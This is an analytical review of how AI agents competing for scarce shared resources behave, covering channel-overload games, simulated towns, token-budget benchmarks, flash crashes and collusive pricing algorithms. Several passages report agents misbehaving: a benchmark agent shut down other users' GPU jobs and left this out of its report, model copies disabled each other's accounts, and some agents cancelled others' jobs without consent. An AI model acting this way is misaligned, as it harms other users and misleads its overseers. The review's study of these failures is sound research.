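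The variance argument also fails in the scarcest case, where the overloads came from too many requests on average and smaller swings in demand would not have helped. Overloading a single unit takes at least two requests, so an overload rate of 91.5 percent means average demand was at least 1.83. When average demand is above capacity, larger swings reduce overloads because they produce more rounds with few requests. If seven devices all followed one shared coin flip, they would overload a single unit half the time, compared with 93.8 percent if each flipped its own coin.

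### Who wins when the channel fails

When only one unit was available, overloads were most frequent, but the followers at level 5 won 84.2 percent of the time. Johnson presents this as individuals benefiting while the system fails.

A device wins a round either by asking for the channel when it isn't overloaded or by holding back when it is. Only 8.5 percent of rounds had no overload, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points must have come from holding back. The followers' models predicted heavy demand, so the followers stayed away and scored a point each time. A hospital monitor that won this way would have correctly predicted that the channel was full and not sent the alert.

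### Commercial models

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game, with the same scoring rule, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In each of 43 runs, three or four agents competed for one or two units over 30 to 100 rounds. The prompt included N and C, unlike in Johnson's study, as well as recent attendance.

With four agents and two units, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) caused overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) caused them in 53.8 percent. Both rates were much higher than the 31.25 percent for coin flips.

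Mori and Johnson warn that this comparison isn't fully controlled. The runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. Mori and Johnson report no margins of error for the two figures. Johnson's later paper cites the result as evidence that more capable models were worse, without repeating the warning.

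The coins are also a harsh standard, because the agents had a different goal. The prompts told them to win as many rounds as possible, not to keep demand within capacity. Suppose that all four agents ask with the same probability p. An agent that asks wins if at most one of the other three asks, and an agent that holds back wins if all three ask. Neither choice is better when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

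which gives p = 0.65. Four agents that ask at this rate cause overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8 percent is therefore roughly what self-interested players would produce under this scoring rule. An operator who wants fewer overloads could start by changing what the agents gain from asking.

The larger models' overload rate of 0.725 needs a further explanation, because these agents asked too often even though they knew the capacity. An overload requires at least three requests, so average demand for the two units was at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2.

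Prompts had a bigger effect than model size. In another set of runs, three agents on the larger models, all prompted with the same personality, competed for one unit. Cautious agents caused overloads in 25 percent of rounds, contrarians in 70 percent, trend-followers in 81 percent and optimists in 89 percent. The capacity ratio was always 1/3, so a forecaster who used only C and N would have predicted the same rate for all four groups. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the ratio alone determines the outcome.

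The cautious agents' low rate may hide another kind of failure, because someone who watched only for overloads would not notice a device that had effectively gone offline. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents from all the runs by behavior and found that about a quarter seldom asked. These agents' longest waits between successful requests averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. More than half the agents with cautious prompts were in this group.

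### Why unpredictable rivals can help

Mori and Johnson argue that "unpredictability is not noise but a safety mechanism". As in the two-route game, agents that react alike to the same record all move at once. An agent that decides by coin toss doesn't move with the others, and its rivals can't predict when it will ask for the resource. But the overload rate of a group of such agents is easy to calculate.

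Their formula shows how much acting alike can cost:

variance of demand = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here p is the probability that an agent asks, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. For four agents with p = 0.5, the variance in the number that ask is 1 if their choices are independent and 2.5 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, either all four ask or none do. With two units available, the overload rate is then 50 percent, compared with 31.25 percent for independent choices.

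The argument is sound, but their own data provide little evidence that synchronization caused the overloads. For the groups with a shared personality, they calculated a diversity score that is 3 if the agents' choices are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The scores ranged from 2.88 to 2.98. These agents were asking too often. Three independent agents that each ask in 80 percent of rounds would overload a single unit about 90 percent of the time, close to the optimists' overload rate of 89 percent.

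Randomness also helps only if the agents ask at the right average rate. In some runs, Mori and Johnson reversed 15 percent of the agents' decisions at random. If four agents always decided to ask when two units were available, these reversals would still leave 89 percent of rounds overloaded. Having each agent ask with probability C/N protects the system mainly because it sets the right average rate.

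### When agents can ask for more

So far, every agent has either asked for one unit or held back. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents chose how much to request. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. Each requested between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total, R, exceeded 20, every agent received its request multiplied by (20/R)².

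If each of the five agents asks for 4, each gets 4. If each asks for 8, the total is 40, the multiplier is 1/4 and each gets 2, which wastes half the server's capacity.

Yet asking for 8 is best for any single agent. If four agents ask for 4 and one asks for 8, the total is 24 and the multiplier is 0.69, so the agent that asked for 8 gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. More generally, if the other four request S in total, an agent that requests x under throttling receives 400x/(S + x)², which rises until x equals S. Since S is at least 8 and no agent can request more than 8, asking for the maximum is always best. If the agents care only about their own work, the one obvious outcome is that all five ask for 8, which is bad for all of them.

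Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, with five rounds per run and three repetitions. One prompt put the agent's own quality first, one put staying within capacity first, and one gave both goals without ranking them. Agents wasted less capacity under the second and third prompts than under the first, but throttling still occurred under all three. Some agents kept their requests high even though they received a report on the allocations after every round.

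This experiment had enough capacity for everyone, since each agent could have had 4 teraflops. The throttling rule tempted agents to request more than that. An operator could remove the temptation without adding capacity, for example by capping each request at 4 teraflops.

Another of their experiments kept the shortage the same and changed the queue's rules. Three agents each needed 10 hours on a graphics processor, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford, enough for two of the three jobs. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other and finish, leaving the second unable to finish. When it cost $80, the alliance was only temporary and such failures were less common. The shortage made it likely that an agent would go without, but the queue's rules influenced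 which one.

### Scarcity outside the two-action game

Real software can run short of a shared resource in the same way. *HiveMind* (2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three of them failed after using about 45,000 tokens each, which wasted roughly 15 minutes of work. The common tools for running such agents treat access to the model as unlimited, so they don't check whether the agents' demand will exceed the provider's limit. *HiveMind* proposes a scheduler that limits how many agents run at once and slows them down when the provider starts limiting their requests. The scheduler would change the outcome without changing the total number of agents or the provider's limit.

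Some agents take resources from others instead of asking or waiting. In a test from *ClashBench* (2026), an agent needed a graphics processor, but two other users' training jobs were using most of its memory. The agent shut down those jobs, completed its own task and did not mention the shutdown in its final report. A forecast based on C and N assumes that systems leave each other's shares alone. Scarcity gave this agent a reason to take the others' shares, and the result would have counted as a success in a tally of overloads.

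The limitations Johnson lists include the two-action game and the grouping. Outside code created the groups through a system of loyalty and defection, so it is unknown whether devices would form such groups themselves. He defends the small populations and models as realistic for devices without a reliable internet connection. But GPT-2, OPT and Pythia are old, and they only continued a string of digits, without instructions about the resource. The commercial models in Mori and Johnson's runs are also well behind current ones, and no run had more than four agents.

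Capacity may be the hardest part to know in advance. Both studies kept it fixed. In Johnson's, the models never saw the capacity, but the outside code used its true value to turn each model's forecast into a decision. A wireless channel can lose capacity to interference, and new devices can join. Suppose seven devices expect room for five, and each requests access with probability 5/7. If interference leaves room for only two, they will overload the channel in 98 percent of rounds until someone corrects the setting.

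## Does variety among the systems steady the whole or unsettle it?

Seven devices that all predict room for five will overload a shrunken channel together, because they make the same error. Devices from seven manufacturers might not share that error, but they might interfere with one another in ways that no manufacturer tested. The evidence so far is divided on which effect matters more. Johnson's mixed populations did worse than uniform ones when resources were scarce and better when they were plentiful. El and colleagues could forecast a group of GPT and DeepSeek agents about as well as uniform groups. Shimao and colleagues' committees tended to drift further apart when they mixed models without assigning roles.

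### A limit on complexity

Ecologists have long argued about whether variety makes a community of species more stable. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) traces the debate to a stability condition that Robert May published in 1972.

May considered S species near a balance. After a disturbance, each species would return to its balance by itself, at a rate called its self-limitation, d. Any two species interact with probability C, the *connectance*. The effects are random, as likely to help as to harm, and have a typical size σ. When S is large, the balance is almost certainly stable if

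σ√(SC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger.

The square root appears because the effects partly cancel. Each species is affected by about S × C others, some increasing its population and some reducing it. These random effects, each of typical size σ, add up to about σ√(SC). Once this total exceeds the species' own tendency to return to equilibrium, some disturbances grow instead of dying out.

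With d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the limit is 40 species. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011) extended the calculation to particular kinds of interaction. If every interacting pair is a predator and its prey, the limit rises to about 300. If the species are competitors, it falls to about 15, using the same numbers in the formula from *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023). AI systems in a shared niche usually resemble the competitors.

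May also pointed out that dividing a community into groups can make it more stable. In the simulations he drew on, communities of 12 species with 15 percent connectance were practically never stable, but 35 percent were stable when species interacted only within three separate groups of four.

May's condition is easy to misapply to AI because S counts participants whether or not they differ. If seven identical devices each have a self-limitation of 1, and each extra unit of traffic from one device pushes every other device down by 0.3, the interactions are all equal and there is nothing random to add up. Differences between the devices die out at a rate of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a surplus shared by all of them dies out at a rate of 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8. The balance stays stable however many copies join, as long as the push is smaller than the self-limitation. Among competitors, instability in May's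 model therefore comes from how unevenly they affect one another. Devices from different manufacturers probably affect one another less evenly than copies do, which supports the view that variety unsettles the whole.

But in the model the devices adjust continuously, which favours the copies. If the same devices act in rounds, they overshoot together, like the users in the two-route game. A surplus of one unit each becomes a shortfall of 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 units each in the next round. Devices that watched different signals or acted at different times wouldn't all overshoot at once.

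### Winners that nobody can name

May's condition shows only whether a balance survives a small disturbance. The ecologists Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing studied competition that may never reach a balance, using a standard model of algae that compete for nutrients. The model predicts that the best competitor displaces the rest when there is one nutrient, and that a pair of species can coexist when there are two. Experiments with real algae support both predictions.

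With three nutrients, algae species can displace each other in a cycle. The first species is best at obtaining nutrient 1 but runs short of nutrient 2, which the second species is best at obtaining, and so on. With five nutrients, the population of each species can fluctuate chaotically, but the total mass of algae hardly changes, much as the average load on a route stayed predictable in the two-route game.

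Huisman and Weissing (2001) found in *Fundamental unpredictability in multispecies competition* that even when the fluctuations end and a few species win, it can be impossible to predict which ones. Scientific American's *Who Will Win?* quotes the two ecologists as calling the fittest "as unpredictable as a roll of the dice". The starting points that lead to different winners are interleaved at every scale in a fractal pattern, so measuring them more accurately helps much less than one would expect. If each tenfold improvement in accuracy settled only a fifth of the remaining doubtful cases, about 21 such improvements would be needed to bring the doubtful share down to 1 percent.

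A model's market share could behave like a species' population if customers switch to whichever model gets their work done. Coding agents need tokens, processors and human reviewers' time, and all three could plausibly be scarce. The hospital channel is a single resource, so the same theory predicts a single winner there. Even with five nutrients, chaos appeared only for certain combinations of species, roughly when each was a middling competitor for the nutrients that most limited its growth. Nobody can draw a comparable conclusion about AI systems without measuring what each one needs and how well it competes for it.

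### A chaotic market on paper

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make a similar claim about an electricity market in which AI agents trade. One type follows trends, another trades against them, and a third sends misleading signals to profit from the trend-followers. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to produce an endless, chaotic series of bubbles and to be much less predictable than a market of similar agents.

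They support the claim with a scenario, a classification of emergent behaviour, and an analogy with other systems in which short-term reinforcement and long-term inhibition create complicated patterns. They don't simulate the market or use data from a real one. They also say that agents trading against trends help stabilise the market, and that markets full of trend-followers are prone to bubbles and crashes. So by their own account, a mixed market isn't obviously less stable than a uniform one.

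A small calculation shows how it could be better. Suppose that trend-followers, when alone, turn every price change into one 1.5 times as large in the next round. A rise of €1 leads to further rises of €1.50, €2.25 and so on. Now replace half of them with agents that close 20 percent of the gap between the price and its true value each round. The trend-followers' factor falls to 0.75. After the same €1 rise, the price climbs to about €1.65 above its true value, swings back and eventually settles. (This leaves out the manipulators, who could certainly make things worse.)

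Such markets can become chaotic, as the economists William Brock and Cars Hommes found in a 1998 model whose traders kept switching to whichever strategy had recently earned more. The effect of a mixture therefore depends on how strongly each type reacts and how readily agents switch, and the electricity scenario includes neither detail.

### Copies make the same mistakes

More evidence from real models supports the case for variety, though most of it is about what goes wrong without variety. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents running on the same model often make the same choice, even when they have a huge number of options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half chose one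 of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Identical plans for using a scarce resource can cause much more trouble than identical names. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, which is a reasonable way to get one if nobody else does it. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job.

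Variety changes how failures cluster, but not necessarily how many there are. Suppose a situation has a 10 percent chance of making any given model fail, and 30 agents face it. If they all run the same model, all 30 fail 10 percent of the time. If they are split equally among three models with unrelated faults, all 30 fail only 0.1 percent of the time, but at least ten fail 27 percent of the time. The average number of failures is three in both cases. So variety helps if the whole can survive losing ten agents, and hurts if it can't. Models trained on much of the same text will also share some faults, which weakens the protection.

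Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, because they will have different contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. But none of these experiments included a mixed group for comparison, so they don't show how much variety would help. A mixed group could flood the queue just as badly if every model responds to a crowded queue by asking more often.

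Similar agents can also be very orderly. Anthropic had three to eight agents with the same costs set prices for the same product. Even when the agents couldn't talk directly, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. This makes the market easy to forecast but bad for buyers.

### Rivals that stop competing

Systems that start out alike may become different because they compete. The ecological principle of *competitive exclusion* holds that two species can't coexist indefinitely if they live in exactly the same way on the same resources. Either one disappears or they come to use different resources. In an AI market, the first outcome would leave many copies of a single model, all with the same faults. The second would divide the niche and might end the competition.

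Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated the second outcome with companies whose programs make predictions for users. Each user picks one program, which then adds that user's data to its training set. The number α measures how well informed users are. A user is e^α times as likely to pick a program that is right about them as one that is wrong, so users choose at random when α = 0, and the ratio is 7.4 when α = 2.

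All the predictors used the same learning algorithm and differed only in a few initial examples. If one was slightly better for some group of users, more of them chose it, their data improved it for that group, and still more came. When four predictors competed to recognise five hand gestures and users were well informed, each became good at one or two gestures and poor at the rest. An observer who knew α could have forecast that the predictors would specialise, but not which would get which gesture, because the specialisation started from chance differences in their initial examples.

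More competitors didn't always make predictions better for users. With one of the algorithms, users got the most accurate gesture predictions when 16 predictors competed. With more than 16, the data was spread too thinly for any predictor to learn to predict well.

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) used stricter competition, in which only the best learner in each round got to learn from it. Conditions kept changing, for example between rising and falling markets. The paper's specialisation index is 0 if a learner has no preference among the conditions and 1 if it is devoted to one. The index averaged 0.75 across six sets of real data. Part of this came from a bonus for learners working in their favourite conditions, but even without the bonus the index was above 0.30 in every case, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline. Learners could not specialise when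 there was only one kind of condition.

Li also tries to prove that two learners with the same preferences can't be in equilibrium if there are more learners than conditions, but the proof mistakenly subtracts one from the number of rivals in the niche that a learner joins, instead of adding one. Take eight learners spread evenly over four equally valuable conditions. Each shares a condition with one other learner and gets half its value. A learner that moved would share with two others and get a third, so nobody moves, and each pair of identical specialists keeps competing even though the learners have spread out.

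Specialisation also requires a task that can be divided. Hospital monitors that all need the same channel for urgent alerts cannot specialise unless an engineer divides the channel by assigning time slots or frequencies.

### Five simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, a study by the company Emergence AI, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared mixed and uniform populations directly. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could talk, vote, trade, steal, hit each other and burn down buildings. Agents that ran out of energy died. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources.

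The company's own report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the crime counts from one run of each town:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Emergence AI describes the mixed town's results as "intermediate outcomes" and suggests that variety may partly prevent runaway escalation. But averaging the models' behavior would produce an intermediate result even if variety had no effect. The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. If each had committed as many crimes as the average agent in its own model's town, the total would have been about 260. The reported total of 352 suggests that mixing increased crime, but the table of individual agents in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds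 up to only 237, which suggests that mixing reduced it slightly. Nobody can tell which is true until the company reconciles the two counts.

The deaths are easier to interpret. Nobody died in the towns where every agent ran on Claude or every agent ran on Gemini. In the mixed town, at least two of the five Claude and Gemini agents must have died, because only three agents of any kind survived.

Akkil and colleagues also compared the share of each model's actions that broke the rules. For Grok agents, it fell from 4.6 percent in their own town to 0.4 percent in the mixed one. For Gemini agents, it fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent. It rose from 0.4 to 0.5 percent for GPT-5-mini and from zero to 0.04 percent for Claude. They conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it.

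In Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve*, Akkil says that acts spread from agent to agent, so that a hug leads to more hugs and a crime to more crimes. The magazine uses this to explain the change in the Claude agents, which was three crimes among 8,168 actions. This explanation doesn't account for why the Grok agents became much more law-abiding in a town where two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the crimes. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had crime rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent. That range within one model is larger than any of the four differences between towns, so a single run can't separate the effect of the mixture from ordinary variation between agents.

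Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found that its general character stayed the same, although the numbers varied. If so, an observer could have forecast the fate of the Grok town, whose agents died within about four days.

### Different users, same model

Agents running on the same model can also differ in their instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell any copy about the others. The copies quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs.

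Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how much conflicting instructions reduced performance in less extreme cases. They compared a single coordinator that served all users with a team of agents that each served one. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

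Every agent in a team ran on the same model as the coordinator the team was compared with, so differences between models can't explain the gap. Part of the problem was that many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66 percent of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but in teams of 16 only 10 percent did. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised the teams' scores above the coordinator's for groups of four and eight users. The harm from variety in goals therefore depended heavily on how the team was organised.

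The experiment also gives a reason to expect surprises from mixed teams. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. If Opus 5 and GPT agents shared a budget, the Opus 5 agents would face behaviour that never occurred in runs with only Opus 5 agents. They might give way, complain or retaliate, and tests of uniform teams can't show which. The group wouldn't necessarily do worse, because runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

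### Changing only the mix

To isolate the effect of variety, an experiment has to keep the task, the capacity and the instructions the same and change only the models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for pairs. Two agents each manage a software service, and both services run their tests on the same machine. One agent has 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its six batches of tests. The other has twelve smaller batches and no capacity. If the first agent gave away 12,000 units, the second could run all twelve of its batches, but the first would be one and a half batches short. The study ran 20 valid sessions for each of 25 pairings of models.

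The agents also saw each other's model names. A difference between pairings could therefore come from how an agent responds to a rival's name rather than to its behavior. Running half the sessions with the names hidden would separate these effects.

With more agents, the choice of baseline matters. Suppose four agents share two units of a resource, and each agent requests a unit in 80 percent of rounds if it runs model A and in 20 percent if it runs model B. Four copies of A overload the resource 82 percent of the time and four copies of B 3 percent, for an average of 42 percent. Two of each overload it only 24 percent of the time, even if each agent's behaviour stays the same. An experimenter who compared the mixture with the average of the uniform groups would wrongly conclude that the models had steadied each other.

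The better baseline is a forecast from each model's response function, measured separately. Only a departure from that forecast counts as an effect of mixing. El and colleagues didn't try such a forecast with their mixed group. Repeating the comparison at several capacities would test whether the effect changes sign, as it did in Johnson's simulations. Giving copies of one model different instructions would show whether variety in goals matters more than variety in models.

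The results would need separate scores for how often the resource is overloaded or left idle, whether demand settles, and how well uniform groups can be used to forecast mixtures the experimenter hasn't yet run.

The number of tokens required is an obstacle to testing realistic tasks. Running each of 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens. A simple queue would take far fewer. Twelve agents from two models can form 13 mixtures, and 30 runs of 100 rounds for each mixture would require 468,000 decisions. At 500 tokens per decision, that is 234 million tokens, or about 7 percent of the benchmark's total.

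## Do the regularities hold in live markets and on shared platforms?

Experiments with mixed groups of AI agents are expensive, but competing programs have interacted in markets for decades. Trading programs from rival firms meet on stock exchanges, and online shops use software that adjusts prices in response to competitors. On Wikipedia, bots written by many different people edit the same articles. Researchers can't rerun these cases with one factor changed, but the cases involve far more participants than any laboratory experiment, and owners who keep adjusting their programs.

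### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate US futures and stock markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of it.

Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that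 many contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought many of the early contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand between them, so at 2:41 they started selling too, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. This reselling raised the trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster.

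The price of the E-Mini fell 3 percent in four minutes and another 1.7 percent in the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The price began to recover soon afterwards. The worst disruption to some individual shares came later, because many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically. Few real offers were left, so some orders were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a cent or for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

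A rough calculation shows how the selling rule could be harmless on one day and dangerous on another. Let B be the volume per minute without the program, and suppose that each contract it sells changes hands m times. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

V' = B + 0.09 × m × V

and it settles at B / (1 − 0.09m). With m = 5, the market trades 1.8 times its usual volume. With m = 10, it trades ten times the usual volume, and once m exceeds 11.1 there is no fixed point and the volume keeps growing. An observer who had only seen days with m below 5 would have had little reason to worry about the rule.

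### A crash with several explanations

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-Mini transaction, including the accounts involved, from the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the relation between price changes and what high-frequency traders bought or sold didn't change when prices fell, but that it did for slower market makers. An earlier version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse.

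This is a problem for forecasting a market from measured responses. Someone who had measured how these traders behaved from Monday to Wednesday would have correctly predicted how they responded on Thursday, but would still have missed the crash because conditions that day were so unusual.

In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader accused of placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the orders millisecond by millisecond and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. The paper concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' earlier explanation fitted the data better. It added that even if his orders had been necessary for the crash, neither he nor anyone else in the market could have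 foreseen it.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of some trades had been arriving later and later, starting at about the same time as the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices recovered right after that. The researchers couldn't tell whether traders had withdrawn because they didn't trust the data or the rush of trading had caused the delay.

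The data firm Nanex disputed the part about the mutual fund, arguing that the fund's program had mostly waited for buyers and had sold most of its contracts after the price hit bottom. Bart Zhou Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, gives another explanation in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Some traders normally keep prices in line by buying a share or index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Yueshen and Menkveld found that this activity had broken down just before the crash, which left sellers in each venue dependent on the buyers there. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers this only as "suggestive evidence", and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood.

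Each of these explanations is compatible with at least one of the others. Bart Chilton, then a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. But researchers with nearly complete records still can't agree on which interaction mattered most, so no one could have forecast the trajectory beforehand.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

A single crash can't reveal a statistical pattern, so *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; revised 2013) looked for small ones. Neil Johnson, who also ran the experiment with seven devices, and his colleagues counted an event whenever a US share price moved at least ten times in the same direction, totaling more than 0.8 percent, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day.

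Johnson and colleagues report that the sizes of events lasting over a second followed a *power law*, in which doubling the size always makes events rarer by the same factor, whether from 1 to 2 percent or from 4 to 8. The power law stopped fitting when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, so they interpret the change as the point at which people drop out and only programs are left.

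Their explanation is a version of the minority game. Very fast programs have to be simple and can use only a little of the recent price history, so there are few strategies and many programs end up with the same one. When traders outnumber strategies, the typical gap between the numbers of buyers and sellers grows in proportion to the number of traders. Otherwise it grows only with the square root of that number. One of their formulas gives a typical gap of at least 20 for 101 traders who look at the last two price moves, compared with 10 if they decided by tossing coins. For 404 traders, the figures are 82 and 20.

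However, Johnson and colleagues inferred how many strategies real traders were using from the speed of the events, and nobody measured the number. They also suggested a way to estimate in advance how long a small crash would last, but left testing it to future work. The theory therefore explains a pattern in data the researchers had already seen, but it hasn't yet predicted new cases.

Others think most of these events have a more ordinary cause, a type of order called an "intermarket sweep order". US rules protect the best price on each exchange, but not the second-best or third-best. A trader in a hurry can therefore use a sweep order to run through all the offers on one exchange, even if there are better ones elsewhere. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 events from four turbulent months and found that these orders started 68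 percent of them. In one case, Goldman Sachs's share price fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds, over 58 trades, and the last 57 were sweep orders.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found 5,529 mini flash crashes in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 percent of them, a single large order had moved the price by at least half a percent. A person can send such an order, so these crashes could have happened without feedback between programs. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, which is coarse for events this short.

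These two studies make it doubtful that crowds of similar programs caused most of the events. They don't rule out programs as a cause, because programs send large orders too. Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty market rule couldn't be the cause because spikes were about as common as crashes. That argument works against a rule that affects only falling prices, but sweep orders can buy as well as sell, so they could cause both spikes and crashes.

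The patterns themselves have lasted better than the theory. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis for 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and again in 2021, by which time programs did almost all the trading. Combining their counts with those of Braun and colleagues gives:

| Period | Stocks | Events | Events per stock per year | Share that were crashes |
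|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 | 46.5% |
| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 | 53.6% |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 | 55.5% |

In both later years, events came in clusters, and most happened just after the main trading session opened or closed. The gap between the best buy and sell offers widened beforehand, and large jumps came with small trading volumes. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the usual cause is a brief shortage of offers, and that it makes little difference whether people or programs withdrew them. This may be why the pattern persisted as trading moved from people to programs.

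The rate of events is much less stable than their character. The rates in the first two periods look similar, but the periods cover different stocks, and the first includes the financial crisis, when the number of events rose sharply. By 2021 the rate had nearly tripled.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Markets where sellers post prices show a steadier but unwelcome regularity. Its best-known demonstration is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. If each had set the most profitable price given the other's, both would have charged about 1.47. A single owner of both products would have charged about 1.92.

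The programs knew nothing about the market. Each kept a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge, in every situation it might face. There were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the last round, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

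Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profits. The programs mostly tried prices at random at first, then did so less and less over time.

The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price. On average, two programs earned about 85 percent of the extra profit they could have made by charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. Three programs earned 64 percent and four earned 56 percent. Some runs settled on constant prices and others on short cycles, but prices were usually high.

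The response to a price cut keeps the price high. Under the simulation's demand formula, each seller earns 0.337 per round when both charge 1.92 and 0.223 when both charge the competitive price. A seller who undercuts a rival at 1.92 does best at about 1.66, earning 0.412, a gain of 0.075. If the rival responds by returning to the competitive price for just one round, and the first seller does too, the first seller loses 0.114, which is more than it gained from the cut. The programs had learned something similar. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and over several rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices.

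It is a stable state in the same sense as for the capped booksellers, because a disturbance dies out. It also makes the market easy to forecast and makes buyers pay more in every round.

### Rivals with different programs or different speeds

Both of those programs used the same learning rule and trained against each other, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one round a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year. A real seller would more likely train its program in advance and then run it against an unfamiliar seller's program.

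In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) matched trained pricing programs with opponents they hadn't trained against. Prices consistently fell to the competitive level because each program had adapted too closely to its old partner. When the researchers restricted the strategies that the programs could learn, prices stayed high with new partners. The high prices seen in the laboratory therefore depend on the programs having a shared history or a similar design.

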